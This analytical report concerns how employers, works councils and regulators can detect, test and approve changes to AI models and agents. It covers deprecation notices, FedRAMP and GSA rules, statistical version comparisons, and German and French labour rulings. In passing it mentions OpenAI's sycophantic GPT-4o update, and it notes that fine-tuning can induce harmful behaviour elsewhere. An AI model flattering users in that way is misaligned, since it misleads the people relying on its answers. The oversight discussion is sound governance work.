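Akhtyamov limits which changes are allowed and makes a test compulsory. The October 2026 study concerns AI agents that help a lender check customers and make credit decisions. The agents may change only the software around the model: its instructions, its rules for using tools and the ready-made checks it combines. The model's weights stay fixed. A reviewer can read a changed instruction, see why the agent changed it and restore the old text, but can't do this in the same way with millions of changed weights.

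In the simulation, a program screens 23,000 alerts about customers. It initially flags a case if the person holds a stake of at least 25 per cent. The regulator then reinterprets the rule by raising the threshold, excluding certain kinds of alert, or counting the effective stake through a chain of companies. For example, someone who owns 50 per cent of a firm that owns 40 per cent of the customer has an effective stake of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent.

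The program first tries small edits, such as a different threshold. If these repeatedly fail, it tries to replace the whole check with another from a fixed library. Each proposal has to pass the test of old and new errors, and the program logs the result before using the change. The log entries are linked, so deleting or reordering them leaves a trace.

One rejected proposal shows why the test is necessary. After the rule changed to effective stakes, the program proposed to stop flagging anyone because of a formal designation, one of the most serious kinds of alert. The test rejected this change because, although it would have removed 287 false alarms, it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9 per cent) wrong. After 20 more small edits and four replacements had failed, the program proposed checking the effective stake at the right threshold. The test accepted this change,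 which reduced the false alarm rate by 26.3 points and made only 21 correct answers wrong.

Small edits were enough when the regulator changed the threshold or the kinds of alert, but not when the rule switched to effective stakes. In that case, the test rejected all 1,890 proposals the program made when restricted to small edits. An advance approval that permits only minor changes can therefore leave a system stuck with an outdated method. In the hardest version of this task, a limit of 0.5 per cent new errors blocked half of the runs. A limit of 1 per cent let all ten runs succeed, and no harmful change got through.

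These results are better evidence about the test than about real agents. The simple search program only had to find the correct check in a library that already contained it, whereas a language model could write free-text instructions with side effects that no fixed library would produce. The absence of harmful changes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Akhtyamov looked for them in cases from the same period, labelled by the same rule, so a change that passed the test was very likely to pass the harm check too. The data included no protected characteristics, so the study cannot show whether an accepted change would treat women or older customers worse.

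Akhtyamov argues that a provider could use Article 43(4) for such an agent by describing the permitted edits, the library and the test in its documentation. This seems plausible because an authority could then see every kind of change the agent might make, but no regulator has yet examined the design. The design also does not protect against changes to the hosted model.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

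The retailer's tool and Fibresolve each do one job, but a general-purpose model can draft letters, sort complaints and advise a manager on a dismissal. Its provider may also reveal little about how the next version differs. The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate medical devices built on such models. In August 2026, it asked for comments on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging these devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

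Advance approval arguably works only for narrow tasks with stable tests. The FDA wants planned changes to be specific and testable, so someone must know beforehand what the change will be and what a correct answer looks like. When a system looks for tumours in scans, a later biopsy can often show whether it was right, but nobody can write down the correct answers to everything an employee might ask a chat assistant. Existing plans also do not permit what *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* calls "unrestricted model replacement", but providers of general assistants do replace the model.

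A company that subscribes to a model cannot fill in most of an FDA-style plan either, because it does not know the training data or the retraining method. It controls at most two of the protocol's four steps, testing and release.

But the company only needs to test the model on the tasks it uses it for, not on everything it can do. Suppose the insurance company's claims assistant sorts incoming letters, and those from people whose homes are uninhabitable must go to the front of the queue. The insurer can collect 1,000 such letters and require the same lower bound of 0.90 as for the tumour program, along with a limit on false alarms. The works council could agree in advance to any new model that passes, regardless of who trained it or how. The provider does not have to explain its training, and it cannot tune the model to the test letters because it doesn't know them. The insurer should make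 sure the provider does not use these letters for training after the first test.

This reply is convincing for sorting letters, although the test takes a lot of work. If 2 per cent of letters are urgent, the insurer has to search about 50,000 to find 1,000 urgent ones. It can reuse those 1,000 to test later updates, as long as it doesn't keep trying different instructions until one happens to pass.

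The case for advance approval is weaker for drafting replies. The insurer can check whether a draft contains the right amount and deadline, but people will disagree about whether it is polite or misleading. For open-ended questions from staff, the test would cover only a tiny part of what they might ask, so the works council would have little reason to accept every future model in advance.

The insurer can make the narrow test more reliable by limiting what the system around the model can output. Fine-tuning on one task can cause harmful behaviour in another, and a sorting test would not reveal this. But if the sorting program can output only "urgent" or "not urgent", a model that has also become prone to giving dangerous advice cannot give it to anyone. The same model behind an open chat window would need separate approval.

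The insurer needs the provider to let it keep the old version while it tests the new one, and to leave the model unchanged after the test. Without the old version to fall back on, the insurer can only discover what has already gone wrong. If the provider offers neither, the works council can still approve the test, but only as a check on a system in use.

Ferrario and Hatherley warn that users' experience with the old version can mislead them after an update, even one that passes. The insurer should therefore tell staff which urgent letters the new version tends to miss.

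The advance approval should lapse when the insurer changes its definition of "urgent", for example to include a broken heating system in winter. It should resume only after both sides have agreed on new answers for the test letters.

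## How does the approving side learn of a change and check it?

The insurer can test a new model before using it only if it learns of the change in time. News of a change usually passes from the model's provider through the software supplier and the customer's IT administrators and management before it reaches the works council. Anyone along the way can delay the message, shorten it or decide it does not matter.

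### How 61 days become 19

Suppose the insurer bought its claims assistant from a software supplier, which built it on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire this model on 30 November, 61 days later. The supplier takes three weeks to choose a replacement and then informs its customers. The insurer's administrators take a week to pass this on to the claims department, which spends two weeks finding out what the new model changes and writing a change notice. The works council then has 19 days before the old model is retired. If its IT committee meets ten times a year, as Schaeffler's does, it has about an even chance of meeting in that time.

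Anthropic also emails customers about a model's retirement, but only those actively using the model through the Claude API, Anthropic's own interface for developers. The insurer is the supplier's customer, so it gets no email. It could look up the date on Anthropic's public list if it knows which model its assistant uses.

Even then, the date may be wrong for the product the customer uses. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their cloud services, and software suppliers can stop offering a model earlier. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* gave 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4 in the data company's AI service, about six weeks before Anthropic retired the model on 15 June.

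Some suppliers pass on news of a change clearly. Make sells software for automating office tasks, and its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told customers which models would disappear, which of their automated processes would fail as a result, and what to use instead.

A model's retirement is the change people are least likely to miss, because programs that depend on the model stop working. A careful supplier prevents the outage by switching to a new model beforehand. The claims assistant then keeps running without an error message, and the insurer's administrators have nothing to report to the works council unless the supplier tells them about the switch. The contract with the supplier should therefore name the model and require notice of any replacement.

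Notice of a change can lose the information that matters to employees as it passes through the company. Administrators mostly want to know whether a program will keep running and what it will cost, so an accurate email about a new model may not mention its effect on people. Management then has to decide whether the change meets a trigger in the agreement.

Ferrario and Hatherley want to reduce update opacity, where users cannot tell why a system now answers differently, by giving each group the information it can use. The works council could receive half a page on who might notice the change and how, and its expert could receive the full technical record.

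### What AI providers promise

A customer can request a model by a pinned version, which is a name that always refers to the same model, or by an alias, which refers to whichever version is newest. The model behind an alias therefore changes without the customer doing anything.

Anthropic makes the firmest promise about pinned versions, stating in *Model IDs and versioning* that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But the software around the model can change, including the filters that look for dangerous content and the part that selects each next word. Anthropic says these changes occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior", and it does not promise notice of such changes. The insurer might not consider the difference minor if a stricter filter began to block letters that describe injuries.

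Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". It also offers an alias, "latest", which it points to each new release. Google used to promise two weeks' notice by email before switching the alias, but now promises this only for "breaking changes". The term normally means changes that stop customers' software from working. A new model that answers in the same format but ranks career changers lower would probably not count as a breaking change.

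OpenAI gives the longest notice of retirement, at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster withdrawal.

| Provider | Minimum notice before retirement | Changes to a model still in service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | The notice periods cover only retirement. |
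| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | The weights and configuration stay fixed. The surrounding software can change without a promised notice. |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Stable models "usually don't change". The "latest" alias can move without notice unless the change is a breaking one. |

Actual notice can be shorter than these terms suggest. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although neither model looks like a preview or a specialised variant, and OpenAI gives no reason. It gave GPT-5 users the full six months.

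Anthropic's terms have become less generous. It previously promised at least six months' notice, which Claude 2 users received in 2025, but users of Claude Opus 4.5 received 60 days in November 2026. The notice period also depends on who sells the model. In an older version of *Model retirements*, Microsoft promised at least 60 days for generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, far less than OpenAI now promises its own customers.

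Providers also change which model they recommend as a replacement. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement for GPT-5. By December, it listed GPT-6.1 Sol. A works council that had approved GPT-5.6 Sol should make sure that the supplier did not switch to GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

Companies that fine-tuned a model have a bigger problem, because OpenAI retires their version together with the model it is based on. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning to existing customers on 6 January 2027. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it eight days after its last chance to train a successor through that service. The replacement will probably be a general model with new instructions, which the works council has never seen perform the company's tasks.

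Even without bargaining power, an employer can use pinned versions instead of aliases, keep previews out of important work, and record each model's earliest retirement date in the system profile. Anthropic publishes these dates for its current models, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI lets a program query a model's shutdown date, so the administrators could have it sent to the works council automatically as soon as it appears. But these measures only work if the supplier reveals the model's exact name, and they don't show how its successor will behave.

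### FedRAMP replaces permission with notice

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, used to make providers request approval for many significant changes. FedRAMP (2025) quotes a critic's complaint that these requests often took 4 to 12 months. As a result, some companies ran separate versions of their services for the government, and agencies waited longer for new functions.

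FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) announced that providers could notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking for permission. Its *Significant Change Notification* (June 2026) gives the detailed rules, which sort changes by how much they affect the security of government data.

| Class of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary security patches | No notice |
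| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Adding an AI function that trains on government data | Announce the first plans at least 30 business days before starting and the final plans at least 10 before, then report within 5 business days of finishing and again within 5 of completing the security checks |
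| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Obtain a new assessment |

Only the last class of change always needs a new assessment. For a transformative change, FedRAMP recommends but does not require that an outside assessor review the plans if the security questions need human judgement. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and supply the notices and assessment afterwards. FedRAMP can still demand advance approval from a provider that is under a formal plan to correct its failings, so providers keep the freedom to make changes without approval only if they handle it well.

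Under these rules, replacing an AI model would probably count as an adaptive change, and an agency might hear of it two weeks later. That delay is reasonable for data security if the same data stay in the same place, but it is too long for a tool that ranks job applicants, because the new model could have rejected hundreds of people by then. A works council that adopts these classes of change should therefore require advance notice of a new model wherever the system influences decisions about people.

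As at Telekom, the party that classifies the changes, here the provider, has an interest in speed. But FedRAMP requires the provider to keep records of how it classified each change and to produce them on request. Each notice must give the class and the reason for choosing it, the purpose of the change, its effect on customers, a timetable, and the name and title of the person who approved it. Providers must keep the past 12 months of notices available in human-readable and machine-readable form. A works council could copy most of this into an agreement. The classification records would be particularly useful because they would let the council check changes that the employer had marked as uncritical.

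There is little evidence yet on how well the new procedure works. During the trial, most providers emailed the agencies and uploaded a copy, so the procedure takes little technical effort. Persuading customers took more work. According to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases*, a provider that wanted to adopt the optional rules needed the agreement of every agency using its service, so one reluctant agency could hold up all the others. FedRAMP hoped most providers on its older certification route, Rev5, would switch by the end of 2026. The rules become binding for them on 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June. FedRAMP's announcements do not report how often providers misclassify changes or whether agencies act on the notices.

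### A US contract clause on model changes

FedRAMP's notices concern security, so an agency could receive all of them and still not learn that a model had become less truthful. A new contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, covers this kind of change.

The clause has been in force since 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual procurement rules that it can apply immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A formal rule, with another round of public comment, is still to come. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to.

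According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model is an important feature and processes government data. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a contractor cannot cancel its duties under the clause with a standard form that users click to accept.

If a contractor finds that a material change has made the system less accurate, less truthful or more biased, or has weakened its safeguards, it must notify the government within seven calendar days. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post on buying AI, that the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not advance warning. A contractor that tests little may never identify such a change. The duty also would not apply if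 the contractor concluded in good faith that an update was an improvement, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

The clause offers more protection when a contractor replaces or withdraws a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The agency may also run its own automated tests on the system in the form its staff use. Testing it in that form matters because the supplier's instructions, filters and data sources can make a product behave quite differently from the model alone.

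Many contractors do not control the model in their product. If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor has to tell the agency within five business days of finding out and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Under such a rule, the insurer's supplier would have had to pass on Anthropic's notice by 7 October instead of 21 October. With the same delays inside the company, the works council would have had 33 days instead of 19. The supplier might not yet have chosen a replacement by 7 October, but the council could have used the extra time to prepare its test.

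A single insurer has much less bargaining power than the US government, but Zava recommends that private buyers ask for the same structure when they renew a contract. This seems realistic for the duty to forward notices, which costs the supplier almost nothing. Parallel access costs more because the supplier has to run two versions at once, and a small customer may have to settle for a few days of it.

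### Comparing the old and new versions

Zava writes that an evaluation period is of little use to buyers without their own test suite. As with the retailer's ranking tool, the insurer needs a fixed set of marked cases to run on both versions. It should run them on the old version when the works council approves the system, not wait for a retirement notice, because it can't test that version after the provider retires it.

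The insurer also has to decide how many cases it needs. Suppose the old model overlooks 2 per cent of urgent letters, and the works council wants to know if a new one overlooks 4 per cent. In a small test, such a difference could easily arise by chance. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of the given size, which they call 80 per cent power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of cases for each version is roughly:

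n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate from 0.02 to 0.04, the test needs about 1,140 cases per version. With only 100, it would detect the doubling about one time in eight at best. The insurer could run 100 letters through each model, find two failures with the old one and three with the new one, and wrongly conclude that nothing important had changed.

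Large deteriorations are much easier to find. About 135 cases per version are enough to detect a rise from 2 to 10 per cent. A works council that can only run a small test can therefore still protect employees against a very bad update, but it should not treat a good result as proof that the new version is just as reliable.

Giving both versions the same letters usually reduces the number needed, because letters that are difficult for any model no longer distort the comparison. If, out of all the letters, the new version fails on 3 per cent that the old one got right and corrects 1 per cent that the old one got wrong, about 780 letters are enough to detect the same rise from 2 to 4 per cent. The saving disappears if the two versions fail on unrelated letters, and nobody knows beforehand whether they will, so it is safer to plan for 1,140.

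These numbers apply separately to each group that the works council wants to protect. If one applicant in ten has worked part-time, a random sample of 1,140 applications contains about 114 from such applicants. The employer would need about 11,400 applications to detect a doubling of errors in this group, unless it deliberately collects more applications from the group.

The computer can process the cases quickly, but people may have to mark the answers. If both versions write free-text replies to 1,140 letters and an employee needs three minutes to judge each reply, the marking takes 114 hours, almost three working weeks. Tasks with a fixed answer, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", avoid most of this work, because someone labels each letter once and a program then counts the correct answers.

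Testers used to make a language model's answers more stable by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Anthropic's newer models no longer accept changes to this setting, so testers have to repeat each question. But asking 114 questions ten times does not replace asking 1,140 different questions, because repetition gives no information about letters missing from the test.

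The tools for such tests can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its testing platform for 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that had stored its cases only on that platform would have had to move them just when it needed them. Zava advises buyers to keep control of the cases and the method of judging the answers. A spreadsheet of letters and correct answers is enough, and it works with any provider's model.

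### Detecting changes that nobody announced

A test of 1,140 letters takes too much work to repeat every day in case a provider has changed something. Researchers have developed easier methods that check only whether the model behind an interface is still the same.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) asked two services the same questions many times and used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and an average of only ten answers per question, the test typically detected a changed model in about 77 per cent of attempts. The changes included fine-tuning the model and compressing it to save computing power.

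The researchers then examined commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At 11 of 31 services, customers who chose a model by name received answers that differed measurably from those of the model Meta had published. This comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama and run the original. For a model that only its provider can run, a customer would have to compare today's answers with answers saved earlier.

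*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an even cheaper way to detect changes. Some providers report the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) it produced. The researchers repeatedly requested a single token and tracked the average of these probabilities over time. This could reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It does not work if the provider withholds the probabilities or the software supplier does not pass them on.

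Neither method shows whether a change matters. A model can fail such a test because its provider moved it to different computers, even though it still marks the same letters as urgent. Anthropic's promise allows for such changes, so an alarm does not prove that a provider has broken its promise. Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, 12 independent monthly checks of an unchanged model have about a 46 per cent chance of raising at least one.

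The check that takes less work is best used to decide when to run the one that takes more. The insurer's administrators could run the first every night and start the test with 1,140 letters only if the alarm persists for several days. The works council would then not have to rely entirely on the provider to announce a change, and the staff would not have to mark thousands of letters unnecessarily.

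### What a works council without engineers can do

Council members can do most of this work without programming. The hardest part of designing a good test is deciding which cases matter and what the correct answers are, and experienced employees know this better than an engineer. Claims staff can say that a letter about a burst pipe in an empty holiday home is less urgent than one about a family without heating. They can also include the awkward letters that a supplier's demonstration would leave out.

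The works council needs help designing the test. German law lets it call in an AI expert at the employer's expense, and a few days of advice may be enough to settle the number of cases, the pass marks and the groups to examine separately. The IT department can then run the same test after every change. Hiring the expert before the first approval is better than waiting for a suspicious update, because by then the provider may have withdrawn the old version.

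Works councils can also share the effort. If five insurers use the same claims assistant, each could contribute 230 anonymised letters to a shared set of 1,150. A union or a central works council could store the letters and collect the results. Caputo makes a related argument about American agencies, that one evaluation of an AI system can support the review of many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. A shared result is reliable only if the companies use the system in the same way, so an insurer that has written its own instructions for the assistant still has to run the letters on its own version.

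Access to change logs requires even fewer resources. The works council could ask for a monthly list showing each system's current model, the date of the last change, who approved that change and whether the employer classed it as critical. Someone without technical knowledge can easily spot a new model name.

More detailed logs would help with AI agents. The GSA clause requires contractors to provide a summary of an agent's recorded steps, including which model handled a request and which sources it used, as far as the system records them. An expert could use this summary to tell whether a supplier had quietly begun sending some requests to a cheaper model. However, these logs may also show which employee asked what and when. A works council that demanded them in full would help create the kind of record it exists to prevent, so it should ask for them without names.

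The works council should also check some of the changes that the employer did not consider worth discussing. Suppose it picks five of these at random each month, or 60 a year, and asks the administrators to explain them. If the employer has wrongly classified one in 20 as uncritical, the council has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the misclassified changes in a year, though it must then recognise the mistake. A member who does not understand an explanation can ask the administrator to demonstrate the function before and after the change, or pass the case to the expert.

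## What happens when notice is missing or the parties disagree?

Suppose the insurer's works council picks some changes at random to check and finds that one put a new model behind the claims assistant. Staff have worked with the model for eight weeks, and the employer had marked the change as uncritical. The council disagrees and wants the old model back until it has seen test results. German law gives it several ways to press this demand, but they are slow compared with how quickly the software changes.

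### Talks and the conciliation board

The Works Constitution Act requires both sides to negotiate disputed questions with a serious intention of agreeing. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend starting informally, for example with a private conversation between two people who trust each other, and bringing in a joint commission or a mediator only if that fails. A conversation may well be enough for a wrongly labelled update, since the employer can supply the missing notice and run the test letters within days.

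If the talks fail on a matter that needs the council's consent, either side can call on the conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*, also translated as "arbitration board"). The two sides appoint equal numbers of assessors and agree on a neutral chair. According to the legal publisher Haufe, the chair is usually an outsider and often a labour judge, and the assessors can also come from outside, such as from a union.

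The assessors first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and hold a second vote, in which the chair takes part. With two assessors on each side, the first vote will often end two to two, and the chair then decides. Both sides therefore have a reason to propose something that a labour judge would find sensible. The board's decision, called an award, has the force of a works agreement.

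The parties can lose time before the board meets if they cannot agree on its chair or the number of assessors. Either side can then ask the labour court to decide, as the law firm Buse (2025) explains. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that the parties list acceptable chairs in the framework agreement and ask each in turn whether they are available. This costs nothing and is particularly useful for software that changes often. Mediation is usually faster and cheaper than the board, but a mediator cannot impose a result.

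A board also cannot impose everything a works council might want. In December 2024 the regional labour court of Hesse ruled, in a case about a personnel system, that a works council's right to consent to monitoring technology does not cover data protection. The law firm GÖRG welcomes the ruling in *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection*, because employers and works councils argue about data protection more than anything else. On this view, a council can still get deletion periods or a storage location by agreement, but it cannot use that right to force an employer to accept them.

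Either side can challenge an award in court, and the case can take years. In *1 ABR 23/25*, a case before the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), the award was dated 6 April 2023 and the labour court ruled on it that September. In April 2025 the regional labour court forbade the employer to carry it out. The Federal Labour Court then lifted this prohibition but rejected the rest of the employer's appeal. During a similar dispute over the claims assistant, the provider could replace the model more than once before the courts finished. An award should therefore regulate what the employer may do with the assistant, whichever model it runs on.

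The Federal Labour Court held in May 2025 that judges deciding whether a board exceeded its discretion may examine only the rule itself, according to a summary in the legal journal Betriebs-Berater (2025). A complaint that the board had misunderstood how the model works would presumably fail if the resulting rule were reasonable.

### Orders to stop a system

While the board is still working, the council can ask a labour court for a preliminary injunction against the system. If the employer went ahead without consent, its measures may also have no legal effect for the time being. Covington gives the example of a court deciding that employees did not have to follow instructions based on an AI system.

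The wording of a court order matters if the software keeps changing. In a case about a municipal hospital operator, reported by the law firm Loschelder (2026), the Federal Labour Court held that judges must interpret the order to determine exactly what it forbids. An order against "version 4 of the claims assistant" would leave room to dispute whether it covers version 5. It would be safer to ask the court to forbid a use, such as timing how long each employee takes to answer a letter.

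Agreed bans on using data in court offer less protection. In July 2022 a regional labour court still enforced such a ban. According to Taxi Times, the court ignored time-clock data that clearly showed cheating on working hours, because a works agreement forbade anyone to evaluate the data for individual employees. The Federal Labour Court's ruling of June 2023 ended the enforcement of such bans, as POELLATH's *BAG decides on open video surveillance* (2023) reports. In that case, the employer used footage from a gate camera to accuse a foundry worker of leaving before an overtime shift, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22* (2023). An agreement can probably still keep such data out of appraisals and bonus decisions.

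### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

All these remedies depend on the council having a right of consent. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court decided that a group works council did not have one. The employer, a medical technology manufacturer, had published guidelines allowing staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools. Use was voluntary and through a web browser, and employees had to open private accounts at their own expense. The council asked the court to order the employer to block ChatGPT and forbid its use.

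In *Does the Works Council Have a Say When Employees Use ChatGPT?*, Schulke and Papke, whose law firm, Littler, obtained the ruling, explain why the court refused. The employer needed the council's consent only for rules on how employees behave in the workplace, and the guidelines regulated how they do their work. The employer could not look into the private accounts, so ChatGPT did not count as monitoring equipment. The browser's records could reveal who had used ChatGPT, but the parties already had an agreement on browsers. The council had a right to be informed and consulted about AI, but a breach of that right would not have entitled it to an order against the tool.

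It made no difference to the ruling that ChatGPT's provider might record who used it and when. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024) explains that any resulting pressure on employees did not come from the employer. The firm expects a different result if the employer receives usage data or could get it from the provider by agreement. Schulke and Papke also expect a different result for company accounts. A business subscription usually gives an administrator some view of how people use the system, so the ruling helps few employers that buy an AI system for their staff.

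When employees use private accounts, neither the employer nor the works council can choose the model, keep an old version or even find out which one an employee used. The ruling therefore makes the council's right of consent weakest where the company has the least control over changes. The council might do better to ask for company accounts, which would restore both its right and some control over versions.

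### French rulings on new versions

French courts have dealt more directly with new versions and replacements. Employers in France must consult the *comité social et économique* (CSE), the French counterpart of the works council, before introducing new technology. The employer can reject the CSE's opinion, so a court can order the employer to wait for the opinion but not to follow it.

In September 2025 a Paris court ruled on two systems at the broadcaster France Télévisions, according to *Intelligence artificielle*, a commentary by Grégoire Loiseau of the law firm CMS. The first was a new version of a personnel chatbot on which the company had consulted the CSE three years earlier. The new version used the same technology, learned better and covered more subjects. The judge saw no need for another consultation because no new function was likely to affect employees. The second was a generative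 AI platform that about 800 employees already used and that the company wanted to give to everyone. The judge required a consultation on the platform and stopped the rollout, although nobody yet knew exactly how it would affect people's work.

Loiseau agrees with the first decision and criticises the second for relying on a mere suspicion of risk. But the first decision also has a weakness, because the judge looked at the chatbot's technology and functions without comparing its answers, which change if it learns better. An update that made the chatbot give part-time employees worse advice about their leave could pass the same test.

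In January 2026 another court looked at how a company would use new software and reached the opposite result. Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) concerns CS Group France, an IT company that wanted to replace Whoz, a program for recording skills and producing CVs, with Napta and Cornerstone Skills. The company argued that Whoz already used AI and that little would change. The judge largely agreed that the programs had similar functions. But only two business units had used Whoz, while the new programs were meant for all employees, and managers planned to use the data in annual appraisals for the first time. The company therefore had to consult the CSE and suspend the rollout.

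The judge backed each of the two orders with a penalty of 500 euros a day for at most 90 days, starting a month after formal delivery of the decision. Even if the company had ignored both orders, it would have owed at most 90,000 euros. A company with 2,241 employees could afford that, so such an order depends partly on the employer's willingness to obey courts. According to the journalists' union SNJ, a court in Créteil set a higher penalty of 1,000 euros a day for a press group in July 2025 and ordered it to switch off all generative AI tools until it had finished consulting.

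Employers often reply that they are only testing. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that this argument succeeded in February 2026 for a voluntary trial of Microsoft's Copilot limited to four months. The argument failed a year earlier in Nanterre, where employees had already been using some of the tools for several months. An agreement can avoid this dispute by setting limits on tests in advance, as Telekom's does.

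French employers risk a fairly short delay of one or two months if the CSE calls in an expert, according to a commentary published by Mondaq. European law may bring more countries closer to the French model. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a law requiring consultation on new algorithmic management systems and on updates to existing ones if they directly affect matters such as pay, appraisal or working hours. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the European Commission planned to propose legislation by the end of 2026.

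### What a works agreement cannot permit

Even if both sides agree on a system, a single employee can challenge the agreement. Case C-65/23 at the Court of Justice of the European Union began when an employer wanted to test Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. The employer made a provisional works agreement for the test and copied employee data from its SAP software to its parent company's server in the United States. The data included pay details, social security numbers and tax numbers, which the agreement did not cover. The chair of the works council sued as an employee for 3,000 euros in damages.

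CMS's *No deviation from GDPR standards via works agreements* explains that, under the decision of December 2024, data processing under a works agreement has to meet all the requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The processing has to be necessary for a lawful purpose. Courts can fully review whether the employer and the works council were right that it is necessary, even though the two sides may know their workplace better than any judge. The two sides may not compromise on data protection to make things simpler or faster.

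No form of advance approval exempts a change from data protection law. Suppose the retailer's works council has agreed to any new version of the ranking tool that passes the test on 1,000 applications. A version that passes but collects applicants' social media posts may still break the law, and the council's consent would not protect the employer from damages claims or fines. Each change that affects personal data therefore needs a separate data protection check.

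The case also shows that copying real employee data for a trial carries risks, which an employer may overlook because nobody is making real decisions yet. Made-up records would often be enough to find out whether a personnel system works.

### Sixty days' notice at Politico

American unions lack the general right of consent that German works councils have, so their protection depends largely on their contracts. The PEN Guild represents journalists at the news company Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, from 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces new AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

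NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) gives the union's account of the dispute, in which Politico introduced two tools without the agreed notice. One wrote live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, which appeared prominently on the homepage before any editor had checked them. The other, Report-Builder, gave paying subscribers 500-word policy reports that cited the journalists' articles, sometimes with glaring errors.

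Politico's managers argued that the tools were experiments and that the newsroom's editorial standards did not apply to them (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator, a neutral person who decides disputes under the contract, ruled for the union on notice, bargaining and human oversight. The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as used here, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

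A better model might one day overturn that judgement about quality, but failing to give notice would still be a breach. The union also only had to show that the company had introduced the tools without notice, which is much easier to prove than a decline in quality. These are good reasons to include a notice duty even in an agreement that already sets standards for results.

After the arbitrator's decision, the two sides still had to negotiate a remedy. Politico agreed after months of talks to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union calls this a resounding victory, and the result is as strong as it could have hoped for. But the union had filed its first grievances in August 2024, 15 months before the ruling. The convention and the debate were long over by then, and the ruling came too late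 to undo what readers had seen.

The clause covers new tools, but it is unclear whether that includes a new model inside an existing tool. If it did, Politico could hardly comply, because some providers give only 60 days' notice before they retire a model. Even if Politico heard on the first day, it would have to tell the union that same day, before it had chosen or tested a replacement. A notice clause for model changes should therefore require the employer to tell the union what it knows within a few days and add test results later.

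### Can an employer go back?

Shutting down Report-Builder was simple because Politico had done without it before. The insurer's works council wants the previous model back, which is harder. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update of GPT-4o, it could restore the old version within about a day because it still had it. The insurer has never had a copy of its previous model, so it can switch back only while the provider still offers that model and the software supplier still supports it. After that, the insurer can turn off the assistant, restrict what it does or choose a third model, which would also be unapproved.

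An employer that runs an openly available model on its own computers is in a better position, because it can store the old weights and load them again. It also has to store the instructions, settings and document collection used with them. Reloading the old model does not remove an agent's stored memories. If the agent has spent two months noting which applicants reply quickly, someone has to delete those notes.

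Replacing a whole product can also prevent an employer from going back to the old one. At CS Group, the licence for Whoz was due to end on 7 November 2025, before the court heard the case. The court could stop the new programs, but its order did not provide for Whoz to continue. An employer that wants a usable alternative during a dispute should extend the old licence until the review is over.

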